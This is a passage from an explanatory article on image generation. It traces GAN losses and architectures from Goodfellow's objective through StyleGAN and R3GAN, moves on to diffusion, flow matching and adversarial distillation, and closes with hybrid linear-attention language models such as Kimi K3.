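When the generator reproduces the data perfectly, the two densities are equal everywhere and D* is always 1/2. V is then log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no generator can push V lower against the best discriminator. Putting D* back into the objective gives:

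V = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. It is zero only when they are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they do not overlap. V is then 0 no matter how far apart the real and generated pictures are, so it does not show how the generator should change.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches the perfect generator if the discriminator becomes optimal at every step and the generator's distribution can change freely. Real training changes a network's parameters, which control the distribution only indirectly, and they acknowledged that they had no guarantee for that case. Their first generators made small pictures of handwritten digits, faces and everyday objects. They claimed only that these pictures were competitive with those from the better existing methods. They printed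 the nearest training picture next to some of them to show that the network had not memorised its examples.

### Why the original generator loss stalls

Early in training, the generated pictures are little better than noise, and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. As a result, the generator barely learns at this stage.

The discriminator computes a raw score s, which can be any number, and converts it to a probability with D = 1/(1 + e^−s). The original objective trains the generator to minimise log(1 − D). The slope of this loss with respect to s is −D, so a picture rated 0.01 produces a gradient of size 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested minimising −log D instead. Its slope is −(1 − D), so the same picture produces a gradient of size 0.99.

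Both losses push the score upwards and have the same equilibrium, but the second pushes 99 times harder on a picture that the discriminator confidently rejects. At a score of 0.99, the original pushes 99 times harder. The original loss therefore corrects pictures most strongly when they already pass as real and most weakly when they fail. The second is called the non-saturating loss, and the best-known face generators used it.

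### Mode collapse and instability

A mode is a cluster of similar items in the data, such as all the handwritten sevens in a set of digits. A generator that makes only excellent sevens can fool the discriminator for a while, because the discriminator scores each picture separately and nothing in the basic loss directly rewards variety. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained too long without updates to the discriminator could map many different latent vectors to the same picture. They called this "the Helvetica scenario", and it later became known as mode collapse.

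Training can also fail to settle. In a much simpler game, one player changes x to make the product xy smaller while the other changes y to make it larger. If both follow their gradients, they circle the balance point at x = 0 and y = 0 without reaching it. A GAN, with millions of parameters on each side, can behave the same way. In ordinary training, each step aims to reduce a fixed loss function, but in a GAN every step by one network changes the loss function for the other.

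Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) found in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* that collapse tended to happen within about a dozen batches. It commonly began when the discriminator overshot and sent exaggerated gradients to the generator. The values inside both networks then grew out of control.

For a decade, developers dealt with these problems using tricks that few people fully understood. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tried to replace those tricks with a better loss. They attribute mode collapse to the classic discriminator's ability to separate all real pictures from all generated ones with a single boundary. The generator then only has to move its pictures just across that boundary, and they can all cross at the same place.

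Their system, R3GAN, compares pictures in pairs. With raw scores for which higher means more realistic, the discriminator minimises:

log(1 + e^−(D(x) − D(G(z))))

Here x is a real picture and G(z) a generated one. If the real picture scores 2 and the generated one −1, the loss is about 0.05. If both score 2, it is 0.69. The loss depends on how a generated picture scores relative to real ones, so there is no fixed boundary for the generator to cross. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this paired loss has no local minima in which the generator is stuck with missing modes.

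The paired loss alone does not always converge, as Huang and colleagues proved. They therefore added two penalties on the steepness of the discriminator:

R1 = (γ/2) × E[‖∇D(x)‖²] over real pictures
R2 = (γ/2) × E[‖∇D(x)‖²] over generated pictures

The term ∇D(x) lists how much the score changes for a small change in each pixel, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the generator matches the data, the discriminator's scores should be flat, because any remaining slope would push the generator away from that match.

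Huang and colleagues tested the losses on Stacked MNIST, a dataset in which each picture combines three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 equally common combinations. A separate network read the digits in the generated pictures. With both penalties, the generator produced all 1,000 combinations under the paired loss and 693 under the classic loss. With R1 alone, training soon broke down under either loss, and changing γ from 0.1 to 100 did not help. R1 should be enough in theory, but only for networks that start close to the solution. Early in training, generated pictures look nothing like real ones, and a penalty applied only at real pictures lets the discriminator become extremely steep elsewhere.

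On this dataset, the paired loss solved the missing-modes problem and the two penalties together solved the instability. On faces, the loss alone made less difference. When Huang and colleagues removed all the special features from StyleGAN2, the leading face generator of 2020, its FID worsened from 7.52 to 12.46 in a short training run. Adding the new loss improved the score only to 11.65. Replacing the network's 2015-style layers with modern ones brought it to 7.05, a change the researchers say stable training made possible. After full training, R3GAN scored 2.75 on faces 256 pixels wide, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. The researchers had not tested R3GAN on large pictures of varied subjects or on generating pictures from text.

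### DCGAN and Progressive GAN

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, a GAN in which both networks are built from convolutions. A convolution applies the same filters at every position, so a network that has learned to draw an eye in one place can draw one elsewhere. The generator starts from a small grid of numbers and enlarges it in stages.

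*Comparative Study on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) lists DCGAN's design rules, which were to drop the fully connected hidden layers, use convolutions to resize the grid, and rescale the numbers inside both networks batch by batch. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) calls DCGAN the first practical, scalable GAN and considers more stable training its biggest contribution. DCGAN's coverage was still poor. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, it recovered only 99 of the 1,000 digit combinations.

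Large pictures remained difficult to generate. The more pixels a picture has, the easier it is for the discriminator to find a flaw. When the discriminator can reject every generated picture, its gradients are little use to the generator. Large pictures also take up more memory, so each batch must be smaller, which makes training less stable.

The chipmaker Nvidia solved much of this with Progressive GAN, which Karras and colleagues described in 2017. Training began with pictures of only 4 by 4 pixels, enough for a blurred patch of skin against a background. The program then repeatedly added layers to both networks, doubling the width and height each time, until the pictures reached 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The networks learned the overall arrangement of a face first and fine details such as skin texture last.

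New layers start with random parameters and could disrupt what the older ones have learned, so the program blended them in. At each doubling, the output was a mixture:

output = (1 − α) × enlarged old picture + α × picture from the new layers

The weight α rose steadily from 0 to 1 while the discriminator processed 800,000 real pictures. The networks then trained on another 800,000 at that size before the size doubled again.

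Small pictures are quick to process, so this also saved time. Progressive GAN processed about 6.4 million pictures in 96 hours on one graphics processor. Karras and colleagues estimated that training at full size from the start would have taken about 520 hours. The final version took four days to train on eight processors, using 30,000 celebrity portraits that the team had prepared in high resolution.

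To encourage variety, Karras and colleagues gave the discriminator one extra number, which measures how much the pictures in a batch differ from each other. This makes a batch of near-identical faces easy to reject. The effect was modest. Of the 1,000 digit combinations, a small version of the system recovered 881 with the extra number and 857 without it. They thought there was still "a long way to true photorealism" in general, but that convincing realism might be within reach for celebrity faces.

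### StyleGAN

A year later, *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which redesigned the generator and left the discriminator and the loss function unchanged.

Earlier generators fed the latent vector z into the first layer. StyleGAN first passes it through a separate mapping network of eight layers, which turns the 512 numbers of z into another 512 numbers, called w. It does this because z is drawn from a fixed bell curve, which the features of real faces do not fit. Suppose the training photographs include women with short and long hair but only short-haired men. If one direction in z controlled sex and another controlled hair length, some random draws would produce long-haired men, and the discriminator would penalise them. To avoid this, the generator has to bend the space of z, so that a straight step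 changes several features at once. The vector w does not have to follow a bell curve, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending.

The picture itself starts from the same 4 by 4 grid every time, which the network learns during training. Eighteen layers then turn this grid into a portrait, two for each size from 4 by 4 to 1,024 by 1,024. At each layer, w supplies a style, a set of scales and shifts for the layer's feature maps. A feature map is a grid that records how strongly some feature, such as an edge or a curl of hair, appears at each position. The layer applies the style with this formula:

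AdaIN(xᵢ, y) = y_s,i × (xᵢ − μ(xᵢ)) / σ(xᵢ) + y_b,i

Here xᵢ is one feature map, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and y_s,i and y_b,i are the scale and shift from the style. For example, if a map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, an entry of 14 becomes 1. A scale of 3 and a shift of 2 then turn it into 5. Because each layer first removes the previous scale, a style mainly affects its own layer.

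This makes it possible to combine two faces. If the program takes w from person A for some layers and from person B for the others, the result inherits different features from each:

| Layers taken from B | What the new face inherits from B |
|---|---|
| Coarse (4 to 8 pixels wide) | Pose, face shape, general hairstyle, glasses |
| Middle (16 to 32) | Smaller facial features, details of the hairstyle, eyes open or closed |
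| Fine (64 to 1,024) | Mainly the colour scheme and fine texture |

This division follows from the sizes of the layers, without anyone programming it, because a 4 by 4 grid can hold the angle of a head but not an eyelash. The researchers strengthened it by using two latent vectors each for up to 90% of the pictures generated during training. *Image Generation Models* describes how the network switched from one vector to the other at a randomly chosen layer, so that it could not rely on neighbouring layers having matching styles.

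StyleGAN also adds random noise at each layer, with a separate value for each pixel. Changing the noise moves individual hairs and skin pores but leaves the person recognisably the same. Without the noise, the pictures looked smooth and painted.

On a new collection of faces, the FID improved from 8.04 for Progressive GAN to 4.40 for StyleGAN. Better settings and longer training accounted for most of the improvement, since they brought the old design to 5.25 without any styles. The greater change was that users could now vary one aspect of a face while keeping most of the others.

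Nvidia published the code and the trained networks. In February 2019 Phillip Wang, a software engineer at Uber, used them to build This Person Does Not Exist, a website that showed a new invented face each time a visitor reloaded the page.

### The truncation trick

Some latent vectors give poor pictures, usually because they correspond to faces that are rare in the training data. Users can avoid them by choosing vectors close to the average, but the faces then vary less.

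*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), the BigGAN paper, named this the truncation trick. Its version redraws any entry of z whose size exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold improves individual pictures but reduces variety. FID improves a little at first, then gets much worse as variety disappears. Truncation also caused some of the larger models to produce visibly damaged pictures.

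StyleGAN applies the trick to w, where it works more reliably:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

The vector w̄ is the average of w over many random draws, and ψ is a number the user chooses, usually between 0 and 1. Setting ψ to 0.7 moves every entry 30% of the way to its average, so if a face has 1.2 for an entry whose average is 0.2, that entry becomes 0.9. At ψ = 0, all faces become the same average face. A negative ψ produces what Karras and colleagues called an "anti-face", which often differs from the original in age, glasses, viewpoint and sex.

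They set ψ to 0.7 in the coarse and middle layers for the sample portraits in their paper but calculated every FID without truncation. The published faces therefore came from a safer range than the images used for scoring. Truncation is no drawback for someone who needs one believable profile picture, but a thousand faces made this way may look rather alike.

### FFHQ and its aligned faces

The new collection, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), contains 70,000 portraits at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Karras and colleagues took only permissively licensed pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and paid online workers to remove the occasional statue or painting. FFHQ varies more than the celebrity portraits in age, ethnicity, background and accessories, but the researchers warned that it inherits Flickr's biases.

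Software also rotated, scaled and cropped each photograph to line up the faces, so the eyes are in nearly the same place in every picture. A generator trained on FFHQ reproduces this placement because the discriminator could easily reject a portrait with the eyes elsewhere. Investigators later used the fixed eye position as a clue that a profile was fake.

Alignment makes the task easier. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, prepared an unaligned version of the same 70,000 photographs and trained a slightly modified StyleGAN2 on each version. Its FID, for which lower is better, was 2.70 on the aligned faces and 3.79 on the unaligned ones. The fixed position of the eyes comes from the training data, so a GAN trained on unaligned photographs need not reproduce it.

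### StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3

Many StyleGAN pictures contained a blob resembling a water droplet. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, found a trace of it inside the generator for about 99.9% of pictures, even when it was hard to see in the finished picture. When the trace was absent, the picture was badly corrupted.

They traced the droplet to the AdaIN formula, which rescales each feature map separately and so erases its strength relative to the others. Later layers may need that information. A very large spike in one small spot dominates the map's mean and standard deviation, so the generator can control the strength of the rest of the map by adjusting the spike. StyleGAN2 instead divides by the map's expected strength, calculated from the layer's parameters rather than measured from the map itself, and this change removed the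 droplets.

Another flaw appeared in animations, where a generated head turned but its teeth stayed aligned with the camera. The researchers blamed progressive growing, in which each image size serves for a time as the final output and so has to contain the finest details it can hold. StyleGAN2 trains at full size from the beginning and adds together images from layers of different sizes. The small sizes still contribute most early in training, so the benefit of starting small remained.

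The output still looked like a sharpened 512-pixel picture, so the team also enlarged the high-resolution layers. Together, the changes lowered the FID on FFHQ from 4.40 to 2.84. Training took nine days on eight processors and used 0.68 megawatt-hours of electricity, while the whole project, including experiments, used 132. People who downloaded the finished network did not have to repeat any of this work.

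StyleGAN3, the 2021 system from Karras and colleagues, addressed texture sticking. When a StyleGAN2 face moved, hair and skin detail often stayed fixed to the same pixels instead of moving with it. A generator should have no information about where a pixel is in the frame, but the enlargement steps introduce it. For instance, if a program doubles a 4 by 4 grid by repeating each value, traces of the original squares remain, and later layers can use them to distinguish odd pixels from even ones. Over several doublings, these traces combine to give a pixel's exact position.

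The solution was to filter these traces out at every layer. The researchers tested it by shifting the generator's input and checking whether the picture shifted by the same amount. On FFHQ the agreement rose from 13.6 to 61.2 decibels, so the average squared error fell by a factor of nearly 60,000, though teeth still did not move correctly. The usual score, FID, hardly changed despite this improvement, at 2.79.

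Karras and colleagues noted that removing these flaws could make fake videos more deceptive, and mentioned fake portraits on social media as an existing harm. They suggested watermarking models and having large social media sites check whether images are authentic.

### What people wanted GANs for

GANs were attractive partly because they were fast, since the generator produces all the pixels of a picture in a single pass. The main alternatives at the time were models that generated a picture or a sound one value at a time, which gave sharp results slowly, and variational autoencoders, which were easy to train but tended to produce blurry pictures. Goodfellow pointed out that WaveNet, a speech generator of the first kind, needed two minutes to produce one second of audio. GANs kept their speed advantage over diffusion models. Huang and colleagues compared R3GAN with a diffusion model on faces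 64 pixels wide. The diffusion model had more than twice as many parameters and ran its network 79 times per picture, while R3GAN ran its generator once and had the better FID, 1.95 against 2.39.

Another attraction was editing. Once a generator represents age or expression as a direction in w, adding a small vector in that direction can make the same person look older or start to smile. One way to find such a direction is to generate many faces, have a separate network label them as smiling or not smiling, and fit a flat boundary between the two groups of vectors. Moving w straight across the boundary changes the expression. Karras and colleagues used such boundaries to measure how well StyleGAN separated 40 attributes, and it did much better than the older design. *Face editing with GAN* (2022), a review, singles out this ability to adjust individual features.

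Editing a real photograph requires finding a w that reproduces it. The program starts from some w, generates a picture, measures how it differs from the photograph and adjusts w by gradient descent, leaving the network's parameters unchanged. With StyleGAN2, this reproduced the network's own pictures almost perfectly but left clear differences for real ones. Using a separate w for each layer gives a closer match. *StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation* (2020) notes that it also lets users change details at different scales. But this extended search can reproduce almost any image, including some the generator would never make from a single w. Editing an invented face gives another synthetic face, but making a real person appear to smile at a funeral produces a deepfake, as does swapping their face into someone else's video.

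GANs could also learn image-to-image translation, in which the generator takes one kind of picture and turns it into another, such as a satellite photograph into a map or a sketch into a realistic scene. Each input has many acceptable outputs, so a pixel-by-pixel loss again favours a blurred average. Researchers had previously designed separate losses by hand for tasks such as colouring black-and-white photographs. Class slides from CBMM, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, present the discriminator as a possible universal loss for such tasks.

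The same method can turn a small, blurred photograph into a larger, sharper one. The added detail is a plausible guess, because the original picture does not contain it. A sharpened face from a security camera may therefore look convincing but resemble the wrong person.

In medicine, GANs offered extra training pictures for conditions with few examples. *Brain Tumor Synthetic Data Generation with Adaptive StyleGANs* (2022) used StyleGAN2 to generate brain scans with tumours from a limited set of real ones. Small datasets are difficult for GANs because the discriminator can memorise the real pictures. To make memorising harder, the study used a version of StyleGAN2 that alters the pictures before the discriminator processes them.

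*Beyond Data Scarcity* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used about 3,600 pictures of human embryos from a hospital in Taiwan. Doctors want to know when each cell division happens, but the three-cell stage is so short that few pictures show it. R3GAN gave a very poor FID of about 259 with settings close to the standard ones for faces. The researchers lengthened the early phase of training and made the two steepness penalties weaker overall but stronger towards the end, which brought the FID down to 36.

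They then added generated images of embryos to balance the training set of a program that identifies an embryo's stage. The program then recognised 69% of real three-cell embryos, up from 6%, and did no worse on the other stages. Its F1 score for the three-cell stage, which combines that percentage with the percentage of its three-cell labels that were correct, rose from 0.11 to 0.60. These figures imply that almost half of the images it labelled as three-cell embryos still showed another stage.

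## Do transformers and GANs still lead in 2026?

Transformers still lead in text, but GANs no longer lead in images. Diffusion models overtook GANs on the standard image tests in 2021, and most current image generators whose design is public use diffusion or a close relative called flow matching. Many of them are also transformers. Some of these systems still use GAN training, often to make a slow diffusion model fast. In text, some developers have replaced most of a transformer's attention layers with ones that need less computation, so it is debatable whether the result is still a transformer.

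### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from photographs. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program takes a photograph x₀ from the training set and picks a noise level at random.
2. It draws random noise ε, one number for each value in the picture, and mixes the two: x = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε. The number a is close to 1 at the lowest noise level and close to 0 at the highest.
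3. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and predicts the noise.
4. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. The program adjusts the parameters to lower it.

Suppose one pixel has the value 0.5, the noise is −1 and a is 0.64. The noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If the network predicts −0.9 for the noise, the loss for this pixel is 0.1², or 0.01.

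To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. Suppose that partway through, the same pixel stands at −0.2 and the network again predicts noise of −0.9. The estimated clean value is then (−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.425. The program mixes this estimate with the predicted noise at a slightly lower noise level. With a at 0.9216, the pixel becomes 0.96 × 0.425 − 0.28 × 0.9, or about 0.16. The network then makes a new prediction from the cleaner picture, and the process repeats, often for dozens or hundreds of steps. Many versions also add a little fresh noise at each step.

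The network needs many small steps because it is trained to minimise squared error, which favours averages. A very noisy image could have come from thousands of different photographs, so the network's first estimate of the clean picture is a blurry average of them. Each step rules out some of those photographs, which makes the next estimate sharper.

### The 2021 comparison with GANs

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), both at OpenAI, suggested in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* that GANs were still ahead because researchers had spent years refining their networks and because GANs could trade variety for quality, as with the truncation trick. They set out to give diffusion models both advantages. They improved the network, partly by adding more attention to a mainly convolutional design, and introduced a way to steer it called classifier guidance.

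Guidance uses a second network, a classifier trained to recognise the subject of a noisy picture. At each step, the program shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the probability the classifier assigns to the desired subject. A number called the guidance scale sets the size of the shift. In early tests with a scale of 1 and a model trained without labels, the classifier gave the desired subject a probability of about 50%, but the pictures did not look like that subject. A larger scale brought the probability close to 100% and produced recognisable pictures.

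Dhariwal and Nichol compared their models with BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN for varied subjects, on ImageNet pictures 256 pixels wide. They measured FID, for which lower is better, as well as precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that resemble something the model generates.

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
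|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion, no guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion, guidance scale 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion, guidance scale 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Without guidance, the diffusion model covered far more of the data than BigGAN-deep but had a worse FID. With moderate guidance, it had a better FID than BigGAN-deep and kept most of its variety. Strong guidance made it behave much like BigGAN-deep, with high precision and low recall. When a second diffusion model enlarged the guided output of a smaller one, the FID fell to 3.94.

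Dhariwal and Nichol judged their diffusion model's pictures about as good as those of the GAN, BigGAN-deep, but the diffusion model also produced kinds of picture that the GAN missed. For example, ImageNet's photographs of the tench, a freshwater fish, often show an angler holding it, and they list pictures of the fish alone among those that only the diffusion model produced. Their diffusion models also beat StyleGAN or StyleGAN2 on bedrooms, horses and cats, but Dhariwal and Nichol did not test them on human faces, the subject for which GANs were best known.

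The GAN was still much faster, because the diffusion model took 250 steps to get its best scores. With 25 steps, the diffusion model scored 5.44, which was still better than BigGAN-deep.

### Why diffusion took over

Diffusion models are easier to train than GANs. The noise the network must predict is known exactly, and the task stays the same throughout training, whereas a GAN's generator must adapt to a discriminator that keeps changing. Predicting noise also guards against mode collapse, because every photograph in the training set contributes to the loss.

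These advantages mattered most for generating pictures from written descriptions. A caption can be given to the network as an additional input, with no change to the loss. Developers then found a form of guidance that needs no classifier. The network predicts the noise once with the caption and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without caption + s × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

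If the two predictions for a pixel are −0.9 without the caption and −0.7 with it, a scale s of 3 gives −0.3. A higher scale makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety and can add visible flaws. Making both predictions takes two passes through the network at each step, which doubles the computation.

GANs can also generate images from text, but *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) reports that at this scale it had been hard to keep training stable and make the images match the prompt using a GAN loss alone.

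The remaining problem was the amount of computation required, which latent diffusion reduced. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore pictures, shrinks each training picture to a small grid of numbers. The diffusion model works only on these grids, and the autoencoder turns the finished grid into pixels. With the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, the best-known system of this kind, a picture of 196,608 values becomes a grid of 4,096 (32 × 32 × 4). *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits latent diffusion with making high-quality image generation scalable and widely accessible.

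The autoencoder is also one of the components that still use GAN training. An autoencoder trained only to match pixels produces blurry pictures, so developers commonly add a discriminator during training that checks small patches for realistic detail, as Stable Diffusion's developers did. In such a system, a diffusion model determines what a picture shows, but the picture also passes through a network trained partly as a GAN.

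### Flow matching and diffusion transformers

Many newer systems use flow matching, which simplifies the mixing of picture and noise. With t running from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise, the mixture is:

x = (1 − t) × x₀ + t × ε

The network predicts the velocity, ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. For a pixel of 0.5 and noise of −1, the velocity is −1.5 at every point on the way. Subtracting this velocity from the noise gives −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, the original pixel, in one step. In practice, the paths between many pairs of pictures and noise pass through the same point, and the network can only learn their average velocity. The paths the program follows therefore curve, so it still needs several steps.

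Early diffusion models were mostly convolutional. A diffusion transformer instead cuts the grid into patches and treats each patch as a token, so a 32 by 32 grid cut into 2 by 2 patches gives 256 tokens. These tokens exchange information through attention, with no causal mask because a picture has no natural reading order. In the multimodal version, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses, the words of the prompt are tokens too, and attention runs between words and patches in both directions.

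Much image generation now also relies on the transformer, which became famous for text. The exact designs of the most prominent commercial systems are harder to establish. Wu and colleagues name Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image as frontier systems, but call their own account of how closed systems work "speculative".

### GANs on the current tests

GANs have improved too. In May 2026, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026), in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*, presented CAT, a GAN whose generator and discriminator are both transformers. It builds on GAT, their system from the year before. These are some of the scores in their comparison on ImageNet at 256 pixels:

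| Model | Type | Passes per picture | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 1 | 6.95 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 1 | 2.30 |
| GAT | GAN with transformers | 1 | 2.18 |
| iMF | Flow model | 1 | 1.72 |
| CAT | GAN with transformers | 1 | 1.56 |
| DiT | Diffusion transformer | 500 | 2.27 |
| RAE with DiT | Diffusion transformer | 500 | 1.13 |

CAT's generator produces four versions of each picture, ending with the finished one, and the discriminator checks each at a different size. Hyun and colleagues found that these versions could drift towards different realistic pictures, because each only had to look real at its own size. The early versions were not setting a layout for the later ones to add detail to, which is the usual explanation of such designs. The difference between an early version and the final picture was often more than 80% as large as the final picture itself.

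They added a penalty for differences between each early version and the final one. In a small model, this lowered the FID from 5.43 to 4.06 after a short training run. Training iMF, the full CAT model's closest rival among flow models, took almost 17 times as much computation as training CAT.

CAT makes pictures of labelled subjects such as "goldfish" using parts from outside the GAN tradition. It works on the compressed grids of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, and its discriminator uses a vision network trained by other researchers. Its result shows that GANs can still compete when a picture has to be made in one pass, but it doesn't show that they can replace a general text-to-image system.

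Its lead was also short. In October 2026, Park, Kim and colleagues reached an FID of 1.19 in one pass without a discriminator, in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* They first trained a network to remove noise from pictures at a single, high noise level. They then gave it pure noise and adjusted it until its pictures, as a group, matched real photographs in the features measured by ready-made vision networks. They did not compare their method with CAT, but they rescored iMF at 1.74, close to its 1.72 in the CAT paper, so the two papers' scores are probably comparable.

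Scores this low are a poor guide to which pictures look best, and CAT's is already better than the 1.68 that real photographs score. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) shows how misleading FID can be. iMF scored 3.85 in one pass, much better than the 20.14 that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored with 25 steps. Yet iMF's pictures had visible distortions in faces and fine details, while Stable Diffusion's were coherent. Stable Diffusion also scored higher on PickScore, a program that predicts which pictures people prefer, by 22.04 to 20.13.

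This is partly because iMF was trained on ImageNet itself, while Stable Diffusion was trained on a much wider range of pictures and so matches ImageNet's photographs less closely. But FID was also misleading within a single model. When SoFlow, another one-pass system, took 25 steps instead of one, its FID worsened from 3.97 to 11.56 while its PickScore improved from 19.95 to 20.72.

### Using a GAN loss to speed up diffusion

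The most practical use of GAN training today is probably adversarial distillation, which turns a slow diffusion model into a fast one. Developers copy the slow model, called the teacher, and train the copy, called the student, to produce a finished picture in one or a few steps. Matching the teacher's pictures pixel by pixel would again produce blur, so a discriminator compares the student's pictures with good examples instead.

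The discriminator usually combines a large pretrained network, whose parameters stay fixed, with small trainable parts that use its features to classify images as real or generated. An early version used a general vision model as the fixed network. Later versions used the diffusion model itself, which avoids converting every compressed grid into pixels before checking it.

Chen and Song (2026), in *NitroFusion2*, applied this to Z-Image-Turbo, a 6-billion-parameter diffusion transformer. Earlier discriminators used the features of the image tokens. Chen and Song added those of the text tokens, which in this design have absorbed information from the image. During training they gave the discriminator a description of one aspect of the image at a time, such as the lettering, objects or background, to focus it on that aspect.

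The student learned from 100,000 pictures that Z-Image-Turbo had made in 12 steps, so the "real" examples in this GAN were synthetic. On a general test of following prompts, the student scored 75.9 with one step, about the same as Z-Image-Turbo with eight (75.0). It was much worse than Z-Image-Turbo at writing long English text inside a picture, scoring 43 with one step and 76 with two, compared with 92 for Z-Image-Turbo with eight. When limited to one step, however, Z-Image-Turbo scored only 12.

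Most one-step systems combine the GAN loss with other losses or extra networks. ROAD, a method from Li and colleagues, uses only a GAN loss and a penalty on the discriminator's steepness. They applied it to two versions of Stable Diffusion, SDXL and SD3.5 Medium. The student started with a copy of the teacher's parameters, then trained against real captioned photographs without using the teacher again.

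Li and colleagues argued that outdated discriminators had held such training back. They replaced the small convolutional parts of the discriminator with transformer layers, which improved the FID from 19.02 to 14.54 on SDXL. An ordinary transformer collapsed, so they had to limit how sharply the new layers could respond to small changes.

Li and colleagues also found that training went well at first and then slowly got worse. The discriminator received its features through a fixed random mixture, a common precaution against relying on only a few of them. When they replaced this mixture with a new one, the discriminator could no longer separate real pictures from generated ones, because both it and the generator had adapted to the original mixture. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps prevented the decline.

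ROAD, generating images in one step, reached an FID of 11.03 with SDXL and 13.73 with SD3.5 Medium on a set of captioned photographs, better than its teacher models scored with many steps. This does not prove that its pictures look better than theirs, because ROAD trained directly against real photographs and FID measures resemblance to real photographs. ROAD's student model gets nearly all of its image-generating ability from a diffusion model, and training with the GAN loss makes it faster, so ROAD is not a return to the GANs of 2019.

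### Linear attention and hybrid language models

In text, the main pressure on the transformer comes from the computation and memory that attention needs for long texts. Linear attention reduces both by leaving out the softmax function. The output for a query q is then a simple sum over the earlier keys k and values v, and the sum can be regrouped:

Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = (Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q = S q

The grid of numbers S summarises all earlier tokens, and its size never changes. For keys and values of 128 numbers each, S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries. An ordinary attention head of the same width would store 256 million numbers for a text of a million tokens.

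Simple versions of this idea date from around 2020 but never caught on, because they made models less accurate. When everything goes into one fixed grid, new information blurs the old. Newer versions correct the grid instead of only adding to it. In one called Gated DeltaNet, the update for each token is:

new S = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

Here Sk is the value that the grid currently returns for the key k. The update moves this value towards the new value v. The gate α controls how much old information fades, and β controls the size of the correction. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, a grid that returns 3 for a key of length 1 will return 4 after an update towards 5.

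This is a form of recurrence, the approach that transformers replaced in 2017. It is closely related to state-space models such as Mamba, which also carry a fixed-size summary through the text. Gated DeltaNet's fading gate comes from Mamba's second version. Unlike older recurrent networks, these models update their summary by simple multiplication and addition, so a computer can process long stretches of text in parallel during training.

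A fixed-size summary cannot hold every detail of a long text, so developers mix linear layers with ordinary attention layers. The largest such model at its release was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 104 billion of them for each token, and accepts about a million tokens at once, according to *Kimi K3*, a description the company published with the model. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet that lets different parts of the summary fade at different rates. The other 24 use ordinary attention. They are every fourth layer and the last one, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

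K3 came close to the best closed models of the time. It scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On DeepSWE, a programming test, K3 scored 67.5, compared with 73.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Claude Fable 5. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* acknowledges that K3 trailed both models overall.

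It is less clear how much the mixture of layers helps K3, since Moonshot AI changed many other things at the same time. The best evidence comes from an earlier model with the same 3-to-1 pattern and 48 billion parameters. *Kimi Linear*, the paper on that model, reports that the model outperformed one with full attention on short and long texts when each was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

According to Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*, another Chinese company, MiniMax, used linear attention in its M1 model but returned to full attention for M2 because linear attention had done poorly on reasoning and multi-turn conversations. Hybrids can evidently perform nearly as well as the leading models, but the claim that they lose no accuracy rests largely on Moonshot AI's own experiments.

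Linear attention is also spreading. hfviewer, a website that catalogues openly available models, found it in 29% of the new models it added in the quarter of K3's release, up from almost none a year earlier. This figure counts rarely used and popular models equally, so it reflects what developers are trying more than what people use.

### Is a hybrid still a transformer?

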